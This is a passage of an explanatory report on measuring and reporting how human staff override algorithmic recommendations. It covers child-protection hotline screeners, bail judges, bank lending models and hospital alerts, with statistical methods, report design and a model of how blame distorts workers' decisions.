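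The outer limits would nearly eliminate false alarms at the hotline, but they would also miss many real differences. With only 40 cases, the limits need to be calculated exactly, and Spiegelhalter and colleagues give a method for this. By that method, a screener would have to make at least 13 overrides (33%) to cross the upper limit. Even a screener with no overrides would not cross the lower limit, so someone who accepted every recommendation without reading the referral would never trigger an alarm.

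When many units fall outside the limits, it helps to compare their number with the number expected by chance. Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted the change in MRSA infections at 168 English hospital trusts. Sixteen trusts fell outside the 95% limits, while 8.4 would be expected by chance alone. Some of the differences were probably real, but perhaps half of the 16 were false alarms, and the plot could not show which. One remedy is to adjust the limits to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged units that are false positives.

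With very large numbers of cases, a difference too small to matter could still be statistically significant. For an agency with 25,000 cases, the 95% limits would be only 0.4 percentage points either side of the average. Small, unrecorded differences in case mix could also push large units outside the limits, since they don't average out as cases accumulate. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from the UK's assessment of university research, describes limits that allow for such differences by levelling off instead of narrowing indefinitely.

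### Shrinkage and regression to the mean

A funnel plot shows which rates are unusual, but not the best guess at a screener's underlying rate. For that, the hotline first has to estimate how much screeners really differ. If they were identical, their rates would have a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Suppose the actual figure is 6.1. The real differences then have a standard deviation of about 3 points (√(6.1² − 5.3²)), and the best guess is somewhere between the screener's own rate and the average:

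Weight = real variance ÷ (real variance + chance variance) = 3² ÷ (3² + 5.3²) = 24%

Best guess = average + weight × (observed rate − average)

This gives 16% for the screener with a 25% rate and about 10% for the one with 2.5%. The adjustment, which statisticians call shrinkage, reduces the gap from 22.5 percentage points to about 5. Even that gap may be too large, because a single quarter's data from 25 screeners would be compatible with no real differences.

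The more cases a screener has, the more their own record counts. Its weight rises to 56% after a year, or 160 cases, and would reach 80% after about 500 cases, or just over three years. Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but it also makes a reckless screener with few cases look fairly ordinary.

By the same arithmetic, the screener who overrode 25% of recommendations will probably override about 16% next quarter, even if the manager does nothing. This is regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually partly due to luck, and the same luck is unlikely to recur. If the manager had sent the screener on a refresher course, the manager would probably have credited the course with a drop that was likely anyway.

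Regression to the mean can make ordinary performance look like a decline. The British government set each hospital trust a target for reducing MRSA based on its number of cases in a single year, 2003–04. Taunton and Somerset NHS Trust had 37 cases the year before, but only 23 in the baseline year. It then had 40, 41 and 38 cases, missing its target each time, before the count fell to 17. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend using several periods as a baseline or, if only one is available, shrinking it toward the average.

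Rankings are especially unstable. New York State published named surgeons' death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill their patients were. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter reanalysed the figures for 17 of the 87 surgeons from 1990 to 1992. With the usual method, three of the 17 could be distinguished from the state average, but only one could after shrinkage. In a single year, 46% of surgeons moved from one half of the ranking to the other, compared with about 50% if the rankings had been random. Critics blamed poor risk adjustment, but Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought such movement was inevitable when ranking people who perform similarly.

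### Adjusting for case mix

Case mix can distort comparisons between workers just as it did between groups A and B. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* reports that from 2021 to 2023, judges followed 30% of the tool's recommendations to release people charged with violent felonies, 51% for nonviolent felonies and 83% for misdemeanours. Suppose two judges both follow the recommendations at these rates. If 20% of the first judge's cases are violent felonies, 20% nonviolent felonies and 60% misdemeanours, that judge will follow 66% of recommendations overall. If the second judge's proportions are 50%, 30% and 20%, that judge will follow 47%.

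Override rates also depend on the mix of recommendations. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) studied 8,486 cases in a large south-eastern American county where pretrial staff used a risk tool to advise judges. The counts imply that judges overrode 55% of recommendations to detain and 19% of recommendations to release.

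To adjust for case mix, the hotline can calculate how many overrides a team would have made if it had overridden each type of case at the hotline-wide rate. Staff overrode 26% of recommendations to investigate when the score was near the threshold, 14% when it was well above the threshold, and 10% of recommendations not to investigate.

| | North team | South team |
|---|---|---|
| Advised investigating, score near the threshold | 75 | 15 |
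| Advised investigating, score well above it | 40 | 25 |
| Advised not investigating | 135 | 210 |
| Actual overrides | 44 of 250 (17.6%) | 36 of 250 (14.4%) |
| Expected overrides | 38.6 | 28.4 |
| Adjusted override rate | 14.8% | 16.5% |

The adjusted rate is actual overrides divided by expected overrides, multiplied by 13%. Before adjustment, the North team's rate is above the 95% limit for a team (about 17%) because North had many more marginal cases. After adjustment, North has the lower rate of the two teams, and both are within the range that chance would produce.

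Grouping cases like this is easy to explain, but the groups soon become too small if the hotline also adjusts for the allegation, the child's age and the time of day. HQIP therefore recommends a statistical model, and asks its builders to publish how well it fits. HQIP also advises including patient characteristics known before treatment begins. At the hotline, these would be what the caller reported and what was already in the county's records.

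Some adjustments are harder to justify. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a study of sentencing in which a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted departures from the tool's advice. Adjusting for race might make a comparison between two judges look fairer, but it could hide that both treated Black defendants more harshly. HQIP gives a similar warning about adjusting for deprivation and ethnicity.

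No model can adjust for something that nobody recorded. If supervisors give one screener the callers who are hardest to understand, or the families with the most tangled histories, the score may not reflect that difficulty. Adjustment also doesn't solve the problem of small samples. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter describe exam results from 325 schools and colleges where, even after adjusting for students' earlier grades, about two-thirds of pairs were too close to tell apart. They suggested using rankings to find institutions that deserve a closer look, but not to judge them.

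Assigning calls to screeners at random deals with unrecorded differences between their cases much better, because any remaining imbalance is due to chance, which the limits already allow for. The comparison has to be between screeners on the same shift, since calls at 3 a.m. may differ from calls at noon. The screeners must also draw from the same pool of calls, so random assignment can't help compare teams that serve different towns. Even a real difference in override rates doesn't show who decides better, since the better and worse bail judges described earlier overrode at similar rates.

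### Local policy and differences between judges

If a whole office departs from the average, the cause may be something its members share. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports that judges in the Bronx and Brooklyn were the most likely to follow the tool's advice and those in Staten Island the least. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* (2020) describes very wide variation in the use of a risk tool in Virginia, both between individual judges and between court circuits. Differences between circuits could reflect what prosecutors ask for, which services are available, or what judges learn from one another. Comparing a judge only with others in the same court removes these influences from the comparison, but the court's own practice may still need attention.

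The most striking differences between individuals come from a study by the research organisation RAND. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) reports how often judges made restrictive overrides, in which they rejected a recommendation to release a defendant. Fifteen per cent of judges overrode more than 60% of release recommendations, and 22% overrode fewer than 30%.

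Chance is unlikely to explain much of the variation between judges. If the judges' rates follow a bell curve, those two percentages imply a standard deviation of about 17 points. Judges with the same underlying rate would vary that much only if they had about nine cases each.

Judges' area, age and previous occupation helped to predict how often they followed the tool. When judges departed from it, they often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. But half of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers observed about the judges. That half shouldn't be attributed to judgement alone, because it may also include chance, differences in cases, and traits that the researchers didn't measure.

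Judges who followed the recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who did so at a low rate, yet defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more often. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the judges who rarely followed it did so more often, courts could release more people and reduce racial disparities without making the public less safe.

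This is much more informative than a difference in override rates alone, because it connects the overrides with what happened afterwards. It still assumes that the two groups of judges had similar defendants. The prediction also assumes that reluctant judges would get the same results as their colleagues if they changed their habits, which seems likely, but the study didn't observe it directly.

### Experience at the Allegheny hotline

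*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared three groups of screeners in Allegheny using 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. Eleven senior screeners had worked at the hotline before the tool arrived, 16 junior screeners had started afterwards, and 49 others were temporary or had handled too few referrals to count as either. The groups' cases looked about equally risky, with average displayed scores of 13.3, 13.0 and 13.0.

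Senior screeners were more likely than junior screeners to investigate at almost every score. At a score of 13, the published estimates imply a gap of about 12 percentage points. When Cheng and Chouldechova adjusted for the month and the supervisor, the gap fell to about 4 points. When they also adjusted for the details of the referral, it was about 6. So at least half of the original gap seems to have come from differences in when people worked, who supervised them and what cases they had. A manager who looked only at the original figures would have attributed all of it to the screeners.

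Junior screeners also followed the score more closely than senior screeners did. For each extra point on the score, they were about 1.1 percentage points more likely to investigate, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners. This fits the idea that people who learned the job without the tool rely on it less. However, the difference is small, and temporary screeners followed the score no more closely than senior screeners did.

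Experience did not clearly make screeners better at handling wrong scores. When the fault made a score too low, all three groups were more likely to investigate, by similar amounts. The study examined patterns in decisions, not their quality, so it can't show whether the senior screeners' extra investigations were worthwhile. Supervisors said they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced staff. The scores show no sign of this, but they may not measure the kind of complexity the supervisors meant.

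An overall override rate could fail to show a difference like this at all. A screener who is more willing to investigate will make restrictive overrides more often and lenient ones less often, so the total may stay the same.

### How many cases each comparison needs

The table shows the range that would contain about 95% of results if everyone at the hotline had the same underlying rates and results differed only by chance.

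| | Cases | Overall rate (13%) | Lenient rate (20%) | Restrictive rate (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, one quarter | 1,000 | 11–15% | 15–25% | 8–12% |
| Team, one quarter | 250 | 9–17% | 11–29% | 6–14% |
| Team, one year | 1,000 | 11–15% | 15–25% | 8–12% |
| Screener, one quarter | 40 | 3–23% | 0–42% | 0–21% |
| Screener, one year | 160 | 8–18% | 9–31% | 4–16% |

A difference between two figures has to be larger to stand out from chance, because chance affects both. The hotline's overall rate has to change by about 3 percentage points from one quarter to the next. Two teams in the same quarter have to differ by about 6 points, and two screeners by about 15.

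Quarterly figures are therefore enough to track the hotline as a whole, and to track lenient and restrictive overrides separately. For teams, a quarterly figure can prompt a check of the data and the case mix, but a comparison between teams should use a full year and adjusted rates. HQIP notes that with a longer period, a real problem can go unnoticed for longer. If a team's rate jumps well outside its limits in one quarter, the manager should look into it straight away.

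The hotline could also compare groups of screeners, such as new and experienced staff, over a year. If it split its staff in half, each group would have about 2,000 cases, enough to detect smaller differences than it could between individuals. Assigning calls at random would make this comparison much more reliable.

An individual screener's quarterly override rate is too unreliable to use for comparisons, and a year's figures would reveal only extreme differences. Splitting the rate by direction makes it even less reliable, since a screener gets only about 12 recommendations to investigate in a quarter. Statistics on how well a screener's overrides turn out would rest on about five cases. A supervisor can read five files and discuss them with the screener, but can't calculate a meaningful success rate from them. Three years would give enough cases for a fairly reliable override rate, but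 by then the tool, the county's policies and the screener may all have changed.

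## What should the management report show?

Each screener has about 40 referrals a quarter, so a quarterly report can show little about individuals, but it can describe the hotline as a whole quite well. One page is enough if it contains these eight elements.

| Element | Question it answers | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Counts beside rates | How many families did this affect, and out of how many? | Taking 2 overrides out of 10 as seriously as 60 out of 300 |
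| Separate directions | Did staff add investigations or remove them? | Reading 310 investigations against 300 recommended as near-perfect agreement |
| Score bands | Did staff override close calls or clear ones? | Treating all overrides as equally surprising |
| Reason codes | How did staff explain the overrides? | Blaming staff for overrides that county policy required |
| Trends marked with tool and policy changes | What else changed when the rate did? | Crediting or blaming staff for the effect of a new threshold |
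| Uncertainty ranges | Could this be chance? | Acting on noise |
| Outcomes with their time lag | What happened next, and how long has there been for it to happen? | Mistaking unfinished cases for good results |
| Group breakdowns with a minimum cell size | Did staff treat some groups differently? | Missing a difference that the total hides, or seeing one in a handful of cases |

Trends in override rates are easy to misread because a change in the tool's threshold can shift the rates even when staff make the same decisions. Suppose the hotline lowered its threshold on 1 July, so that the tool now advises investigating 50 referrals a quarter that it would once have advised closing. Staff investigate 30 of the 50 and close the other 20, as they did before. The 30 investigations used to count as restrictive overrides and now count as agreements, while the 20 closures now count as lenient overrides.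 The lenient override rate therefore rises from 16% (40 of 250) to 20% (60 of 300), and the restrictive rate falls from 13% (100 of 750) to 10% (70 of 700). A manager looking at a trend line that doesn't mark the threshold change would think that staff had become more lenient.

The OCC noted that a bank usually can't tell how creditworthy its accepted applicants are until 18 to 24 months after lending, so a report on this quarter's overrides can't include their outcomes. The hotline has a shorter wait. If it counts new reports made within six months of a referral's closure, then by the end of June it will have complete figures for referrals closed on 31 December. It could issue the page in January with the outcomes left blank and again in July with them filled in. If it counted every new report up to the day of printing, there would have been three months for new reports to arrive on the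 October closures but only days for them to arrive on the late December ones.

Rates for small groups are unreliable, and a count of one or two may identify a family if the page is shared outside the hotline. As a rule of thumb, the hotline could print counts without percentages when a group has fewer than 30 recommendations, and hide counts below five on copies shared outside. Hiding a single count may not be enough. If the page shows 33 lenient overrides for group A, 30 of them near the threshold, readers can subtract to find the hidden count of 3. The hotline would have to hide a second number or drop the split by score.

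### The page, filled in

The July version of the October–December report could look like this. The last column gives the 95% range from chance.

| Decisions on 1,000 referrals | Count | Rate | Range from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient overrides | 60 of 300 | 20% | 15–25% |
| – score near the threshold | 39 of 150 | 26% | 19–33% |
| – score well above it | 21 of 150 | 14% | 9–20% |
| – group A | 33 of 150 | 22% (17.5% adjusted for score) | 15–29% |
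| – group B | 27 of 150 | 18% (22.5% adjusted for score) | 12–24% |
| Restrictive overrides | 70 of 700 | 10% | 8–12% |
| – score just below the threshold | 34 of 200 | 17% | 12–22% |
| – score well below it | 36 of 500 | 7% | 5–10% |
| – group A | 25 of 250 | 10% | 6–14% |
| – group B | 45 of 450 | 10% | 7–13% |

| Trend | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient override rate | 15% | 16% | 21% | 20% |
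| Restrictive override rate | 14% | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| Events | | | 1 July: threshold lowered | |

| Reason given | Lenient | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the tool did not have | 27 | 30 |
| County policy | 6 | 14 |
| Different judgement of known facts | 12 | 17 |
| Other | 15 | 9 |

| Outcomes | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Substantiated, where staff and tool both favoured investigating | 120 of 240 | 50% |
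| Substantiated, restrictive overrides | 21 of 70 | 30% |
| Substantiated, lenient overrides | Unknown, because nobody investigated | |
| New report within six months, lenient overrides | 9 of 60 | 15% |
| New report within six months, where staff and tool both favoured closing | 63 of 630 | 10% |

A manager could learn from this page that staff overrode close calls about twice as often as clear ones, which makes sense if they treat the score as a rough guide. Override rates also changed when the threshold did. A quarter of the lenient overrides have the reason "other", so someone should read those 15 files.

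The outcome figures are the easiest to misuse. A manager should compare the 30% with the unknown figure in the next row rather than with the 50%, so the report should keep that row even though it contains no number. The gap between 15% and 10% in new reports could be chance, and the tool had already rated those 60 families as riskier.

### The same quarter on a bad page

An analyst could use the same log to produce this:

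| Agreement with the tool | 87% | Green |
|---|---|---|
| 1st of 25: Screener P | 97.5% | Green |
| … | | |
| 25th of 25: Screener D | 75% | Red |

Every figure here is correct, but the page would mislead a manager in three ways. The 87% makes it look as if all is well, but it would be the same if staff had made 130 lenient overrides and no restrictive ones, leaving 130 families without an investigation that the tool had advised.

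A manager would take the colours to mean that more agreement is better, but nothing in the log supports that. The Polish jobcentres, where clerks changed fewer than one profile in a hundred, would have been shown in bright green. If the hotline's staff stopped reading referrals and accepted every recommendation, its score would rise to 100%.

The positions of Screener D and Screener P in the ranking could be due to chance, and Screener P may have accepted 39 recommendations without thinking about them. The manager can't check either possibility from the page, and nothing on it suggests that a check is needed. The manager would therefore conclude from the ranking that Screener D needs correcting and that colleagues should copy Screener P.

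### Reporting systems in child welfare and banking

SafeMeasures is a reporting service for child-welfare and juvenile-probation agencies, and many California counties use it alongside Structured Decision Making. An agency sends in its case records and gets back web reports that show which required tasks staff have done and which are due. Youth Today, a news outlet for people who work with young people, describes how staff at three levels of Virginia's probation service used the same data. The head of juvenile probation saw the percentage of required meetings held across the state. Local managers saw how many each of their officers had missed, and officers saw their own missed and upcoming meetings. Before that, one regional director drove between offices to read paper files and wrote the next review date on each folder.

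Managers told Youth Today that the reports changed how people worked. The head of Virginia's juvenile probation said, "You can't hide anymore." In New Jersey, where child-welfare workers could see each other's figures, a former official said that staff who rarely left the office came under pressure from colleagues to make visits.

This is testimony from satisfied customers, with no comparison group. The early New Jersey reports were obviously wrong, partly because many caseworkers had not been trained to enter visits, so staff ignored them. Even the executive who ran SafeMeasures warned that "some improvement is just improved data". Recorded visits may rise after such training even if families get no more visits.

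The comparison with overrides also has limits, because a missed required visit usually needs fixing, while an override may be the best decision. If a county printed the 5–10% override range from California on its report as a target, it would be treating overrides like missed visits.

SafeMeasures remains in use in California. CWS-CARES, the project building the state's new child-welfare case system, planned to connect Structured Decision Making to the first version in October 2026 and to add SafeMeasures later. Evident Change, which now runs SafeMeasures, says agencies manage their own users and pay the same regardless of how many they have. An agency therefore has no financial reason to give only managers access, and has to decide for itself who should see what.

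The OCC's 1997 bulletin described a fuller set of reports for banks. "Front-end" reports compared applicants with those the model's developers had expected, by score and by individual characteristics. "Back-end" reports followed the loans and included an override tracking report, which broke overrides down by type and number. The hotline's page should include something from both, because a change in the mix of cases can shift override rates by itself.

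The bulletin also recommended a "portfolio chronology log", a dated record of events that affect lending. It was meant to reveal changes in a bank's strategy that might have altered the model's performance, and the OCC said many banks didn't keep one. The hotline's log would record threshold changes, software faults, new policies and staff shortages. Keeping it up to date takes almost no effort, and nobody could reliably reconstruct it two years later.

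The OCC wrote this bulletin after its examiners found that some banks had excessive overrides and information systems too poor to track how their models performed. The bulletin contains no evidence that better reports led to better lending.

### Hospital dashboards that changed the software

Hospitals have published better evidence, although it concerns alerts that interrupt a doctor or nurse rather than recommendations on a case. *Reducing Interruptive Alert Burden Using Quality Improvement Methodology* (Chaparro, Hussain and colleagues, 2020) describes a dashboard at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio. It covered six months of alerts at a time, with details of the patient, who saw the alert, what they did and any explanation they typed. Nearly 170 different alerts were active, but 25 of them produced 90% of the interruptions, so the team started with those.

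The team used the dashboard to see who received the most warnings, so that they could look for faults in the software. A handful of staff in one specialty received nearly half of one alert's warnings, and the alert turned out to conflict with how that specialty worked. Another alert had appeared several hundred times for a single patient because it would not stop until a nurse completed a particular record, but the screen didn't show doctors this. Ranking staff by number of dismissals might have made those most affected by these faults look most to blame.

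Interruptions fell from 7,250 a week to 4,400 by October 2018. Alerts per 1,000 hours that staff spent logged in also fell, so a quieter hospital doesn't explain the drop. The team checked whether removing warnings did harm. Staff reviewed patients' tobacco history just as often after the team switched off a reminder to do so, but the share of admission orders signed within 24 hours fell slightly after it changed the reminder to sign them.

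*Optimization of drug–drug interaction alert rules* (Simpao, Ahumada and Desai, 2015) reports a similar result from another children's hospital. The hospital used a dashboard to find irrelevant warnings about drug interactions and switched them off in three rounds. Alerts to pharmacists fell from about 59 per 100 orders to 25. The researchers suggested that this let pharmacists pay more attention to the warnings that mattered.

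These studies are good evidence that override data can help an organisation improve its software. Neither hospital had a comparison group, but the decreases were large and followed specific changes. The studies are much weaker evidence that patients were safer. The equivalent improvement at the hotline would be to find a type of referral that the tool often gets wrong and fix the tool.

### Reason codes

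Reason codes can be an unreliable guide to what needs fixing, because staff often choose whatever closes the dialog box. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined records from two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that an override took place. When they typed an explanation instead, 68% of the entries were meaningless characters.

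People often select "Other" instead of giving a specific reason for an override. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction warnings in primary care, doctors and other prescribers chose it for 98 of 496 overrides and added an explanation for only 18 of those. Requiring a typed explanation may not help much, given what staff typed in the Saudi hospitals.

A badly designed list can also push people towards reasons that don't fit. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Three options describing what the doctor planned to do next made up 88% of the override reasons: "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" and "will discuss with patient". In typed comments, doctors gave reasons that weren't on the list. They said that they disagreed with the recommendation,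 that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, that another doctor was responsible, or that the warning disrupted their work. A manager who counted only the selected reasons would think that doctors were postponing a decision, when some had already made one.

Override codes that name a planned action have an advantage, because someone can check whether the clinician took it. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", at 44% of overrides. A clinic could look for the blood test or follow-up appointment that this code implies. Plausible reasons don't guarantee sound decisions, since reviewers judged about a third of all the overrides inappropriate.

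The hotline's four codes are a reasonable start. The first three correspond roughly to the OCC's informational, policy and intuitive overrides. Few workers would tick a box marked "gut feeling", so the label "different judgement of known facts" is likely to get more honest answers. The software should fill in the policy code automatically where a rule clearly applies, such as a rule that sends families with open cases to investigation. For the first code, the screener should name the fact in a few words ("aunt moved in last week"). Each quarter, someone should read all the "other" entries and turn any common explanation into a new code. With 24 entries, this would take an hour or two.

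Most systems ask for a reason only when staff disagree with the tool. This makes agreement quicker but makes the reasons harder to interpret. Suppose 12 of the 60 lenient overrides mention a relative who has moved in to help. To judge whether this fact persuades staff to close a referral, the hotline needs to know how often it also came up in the 240 cases where staff accepted a recommendation to investigate. If it came up in 48 of them, it was equally common in both groups (20%) and probably had little influence. The hotline can't check this, because nobody recorded reasons for the 240.

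Asking for a reason every time would solve this problem but add 870 explanations a quarter, and tired staff might start typing nonsense. It would take less work to ask about every decision during one randomly chosen week each quarter, which would cover about 77 referrals. Agreeing and overriding would take equal effort that week, so the hotline could also see whether override rates rose. One week is too short to detect anything but a large rise, so the hotline would have to combine results from several quarters.

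### Checks on agreement

Reason codes and override rates provide little information about the 870 decisions that matched the recommendation. Review time, case reading and test cases can provide some of the missing information.

Review time is the easiest measure to collect, since the software can record when a screener opens the family's records, sees the score and enters a decision. If someone accepts a recommendation to close a referral 15 seconds after opening a long family history, they can't have read much of it. But a screener may have done most of the thinking during the phone call, before opening anything. A long review may mean that the screener read carefully or that they were away from their desk, and people who know that their manager tracks review time can leave a file open.

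Short reviews may also reflect how little time staff have. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. If the hotline's review times fall during a busy month, the manager should check staffing before concluding that screeners have become careless.

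Reading case files is slow but gives the fullest picture, and the sample of 120 files described earlier would cover agreements as well as overrides. The manager should keep that random sample separate from files picked because they looked odd. Reading the 15 "other" cases may reveal a problem with the form, but the manager can't use the share of mistakes among them to estimate the share among the other 985 referrals.

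Test cases have answers that experts agreed on in advance. Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool Guidance* (2025) describes such a test for hospitals' electronic prescribing systems. It checks whether the software warns of common medication errors known to cause serious harm. As Chaparro and colleagues note, the test also has a category for unnecessary warnings, so a hospital can't do well by warning about everything. The test doesn't assess the doctors who see the warnings.

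A test of staff should have the same balance, with some recommendations deliberately wrong and some right. The hotline could use the wrong ones to estimate s, the share of the tool's errors that staff catch, and the right ones to estimate f, the share of correct recommendations that they overturn. If 25 screeners each got two referrals with wrong recommendations and caught 30 of the 50, the estimate of s would be 60%, with a plausible range of about 46% to 72%. That estimate is useful for the hotline as a whole, but two cases are too few to judge an individual screener.

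Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make staff look better than they are. A written test also leaves out the caller's voice and the chance to ask another question. Training sessions are the safer choice for a child-protection hotline, because putting invented families into the live queue may make a real child wait longer. Staff will be unusually alert in a training session, so the manager can treat the result as the best they are likely to do on an ordinary day.

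### Who sees what

Different people need different amounts of detail. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, people correct individual outputs before they cause harm. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns and change the software, the task or the organisation. In compliance oversight, people enforce legal and contractual duties. Longer-term oversight often relies on aggregate data. The framework is a proposal that hasn't been tested, but it fits the hotline well.

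| Who | What they see | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Screener | Their own cases, with recommendations, decisions and later outcomes | Any time |
| Team supervisor | The team's overrides, case by case, with reasons and notes | Weekly |
| Staff who maintain the tool | Scores, decisions, reasons and times, without screeners' names | Monthly |
| Hotline manager | The one-page report, and team rates adjusted for case mix | Quarterly, with team rates once a year |
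| County leaders and auditors | The four quarterly pages, the results of case reading and a list of changes made | Yearly |

Only the screener and the supervisor see information attached to a name, and they see individual cases rather than rates. The people who maintain the tool need frequent data because a fault like Allegheny's can keep showing wrong scores until someone notices. For other readers, the schedule should depend on volume. The OCC expected banks with many loans to report quarterly or even monthly, but accepted that a small bank might need 6 to 12 months, or longer, to collect enough loans for a valid analysis. A hotline with 200 referrals a quarter should probably produce the page once a year.

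### Thresholds that prompt a question

With four separate score bands and 95% limits, chance alone will put at least one rate outside its limits in nearly one in five quarterly reports. Next to each limit, the page should therefore give a question, the name of the person who will answer it and a deadline. For lenient overrides, it might say, "If the rate is below 15% or above 25%, what changed? The data lead will reply within two weeks." The lower limit matters as much as the upper one, since a sudden fall may mean that staff have stopped checking the recommendations.

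The data lead would check the data first, then the event log and the mix of cases, and finally read some of the files and talk to staff. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why the last step is necessary. At the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, staff dismissals of one warning rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. The warning appeared when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Executives had a dashboard, but Al Wahsh and colleagues point out that it couldn't show why a trend had changed.

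The technical team found no fault in the warning's logic and no recent change to it. A panel of more than thirty experts didn't recognise the warning. The explanation came from interviews with people at the site. The hospital system had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, and the site had unusually complex patients and many new nurses. The nurses also thought checking isolation precautions was the infection-control team's job, and the hospital had in fact designed the warning for that team and only later started showing it to nurses.

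Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the warning only to infection-control staff, but give no figures on what happened afterwards. A manager who had blamed the nurses for the spike would probably have sent them for retraining. The hotline's findings on questions like this should go into the event log, with the date, so that next year's manager doesn't have to ask again.

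## What happens when workers are judged by their override rate?

Suppose the hotline's manager announces that override rates will count in screeners' annual reviews. A screener then takes a call about a family. The tool recommends investigating, but the screener thinks a visit would achieve nothing. If the screener closes the referral and a child is later hurt, everyone can see who went against the tool. If the screener agrees and investigators find nothing, the visit was needless, but few people will notice, and anyone who does will probably blame the tool. Agreeing is therefore safer for the screener, even if they are fairly sure the tool is wrong.

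### A model of blame

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) treats a recommendation as a default that is risky to reject. In its model, the organisation and the worker want the same thing, except that the worker suffers an extra penalty for a mistake made against the tool's advice. The penalty might come from an audit or public criticism, or the worker might feel worse about a mistake that following the tool would have avoided.

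For the hotline's recommendations to investigate, let:

- n = the harm done by a needless investigation
- m = the harm done by closing a referral that needed an investigation
- d = the extra penalty for the screener when a closure against the tool's advice turns out to be a mistake

A screener who puts the chance that a family needs an investigation at p expects harm of p × m from closing the referral and (1 − p) × n from investigating. Without a penalty, closing is better when p is below n ÷ (n + m). The penalty lowers that threshold:

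Highest risk at which the screener closes = n ÷ (n + m + d)

If n = 2 and m = 3, a screener with no fear of blame (d = 0) closes referrals with a risk of up to 40%. If d = 5, the screener closes only those with a risk of up to 20%. The screener would then investigate a family at 30% risk, even though closing the referral would do less harm on average than investigating (0.9 against 1.4).

In an example adapted from the paper, the tool recommends investigating 300 families in a quarter. Of these families, 150 clearly need an investigation, and screeners' risk estimates for the other 150 are accurate and range evenly from 0% to 100%.

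| | No penalty | Penalty for overrides that go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient overrides | 60 (20%) | 30 (10%) |
| Closures that were mistakes | 12 | 3 |
| Needless investigations | 27 | 48 |
| Total harm (3 per mistaken closure, 2 per needless investigation) | 90 | 105 |

The penalty prevents nine mistaken closures but causes 21 needless investigations, so the hotline does more harm overall. A county that gave more weight to missed children would get different totals, but the penalty would still make screeners more cautious than the county wanted.

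McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty never makes people follow the tool less and never improves decisions. It does the most damage in uncertain cases, because the penalty applies only to mistakes and a worker who is sure of the answer doesn't expect to make one. In some situations, giving a recommendation is worse than giving none. As a partial remedy, they suggest making the distorting recommendation less often, or withholding recommendations in the cases where the tool is least certain. Allegheny's tool does something similar by setting no default for most scores in the middle of the range.

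A target for the override rate can be worse than blame for mistakes, because it penalises correct overrides too. McLaughlin and Spiess don't model a target, but one is easy to add. If the screener receives a penalty of k for every override, right or wrong, the threshold becomes (n − k) ÷ (n + m). With k = 1 it falls to 20%, the same as before. With k = 2 it falls to zero, and the screener won't close a referral even when certain that the family is fine.

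The model is theoretical and uses no data on real workers. Its main version also assumes that workers share the organisation's goals and judge risks correctly. If they don't, pressure to agree with the system's recommendations might improve their decisions.

### Cover from blame, and its limits

A recommendation can also protect someone who takes a risk. In the November 2024 version of the Kentucky bail study, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 40% in marginal cases. This fits Albright's view that the recommendations shielded judges from blame.

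If that is right, the safest choice for the worker depends on what the tool recommends, and need not be the harsher option. At the hotline, a recommendation to close a referral would help protect the screener who closes it from blame, so a screener who felt uneasy about a call might close it anyway. This protection can also do good, because a judge who thought release was right but feared bad press could order it when the tool recommended it.

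The 40% increase is good evidence that recommendations change decisions, but weaker evidence that they do so because of blame. Kentucky's recommendations came from a new law, and some judges may have released more people because they thought the legislature wanted them to.

A tool also protects workers from blame only if the people who might blame them accept it as an excuse. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in US pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia. Most were pretrial officers or their supervisors. Virginia's pretrial officers interview defendants in jail, fill in a risk assessment and send the court a recommendation, which they can change if they disagree with the tool.

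One officer told Riley that they always recommended against bond for people charged with rape, even when the tool recommended release, so that a later crime "can't come back on pretrial". The officer preferred to override the tool and leave it to the judge to overrule that decision. Another did the same for people charged with sexual offences against children because of "the optics", but acknowledged that these defendants often had no record. Prosecutors had made some officers feel personally responsible for the tool's recommendations. One agency responded by printing a disclaimer on every report saying that the software had generated the recommendation automatically.

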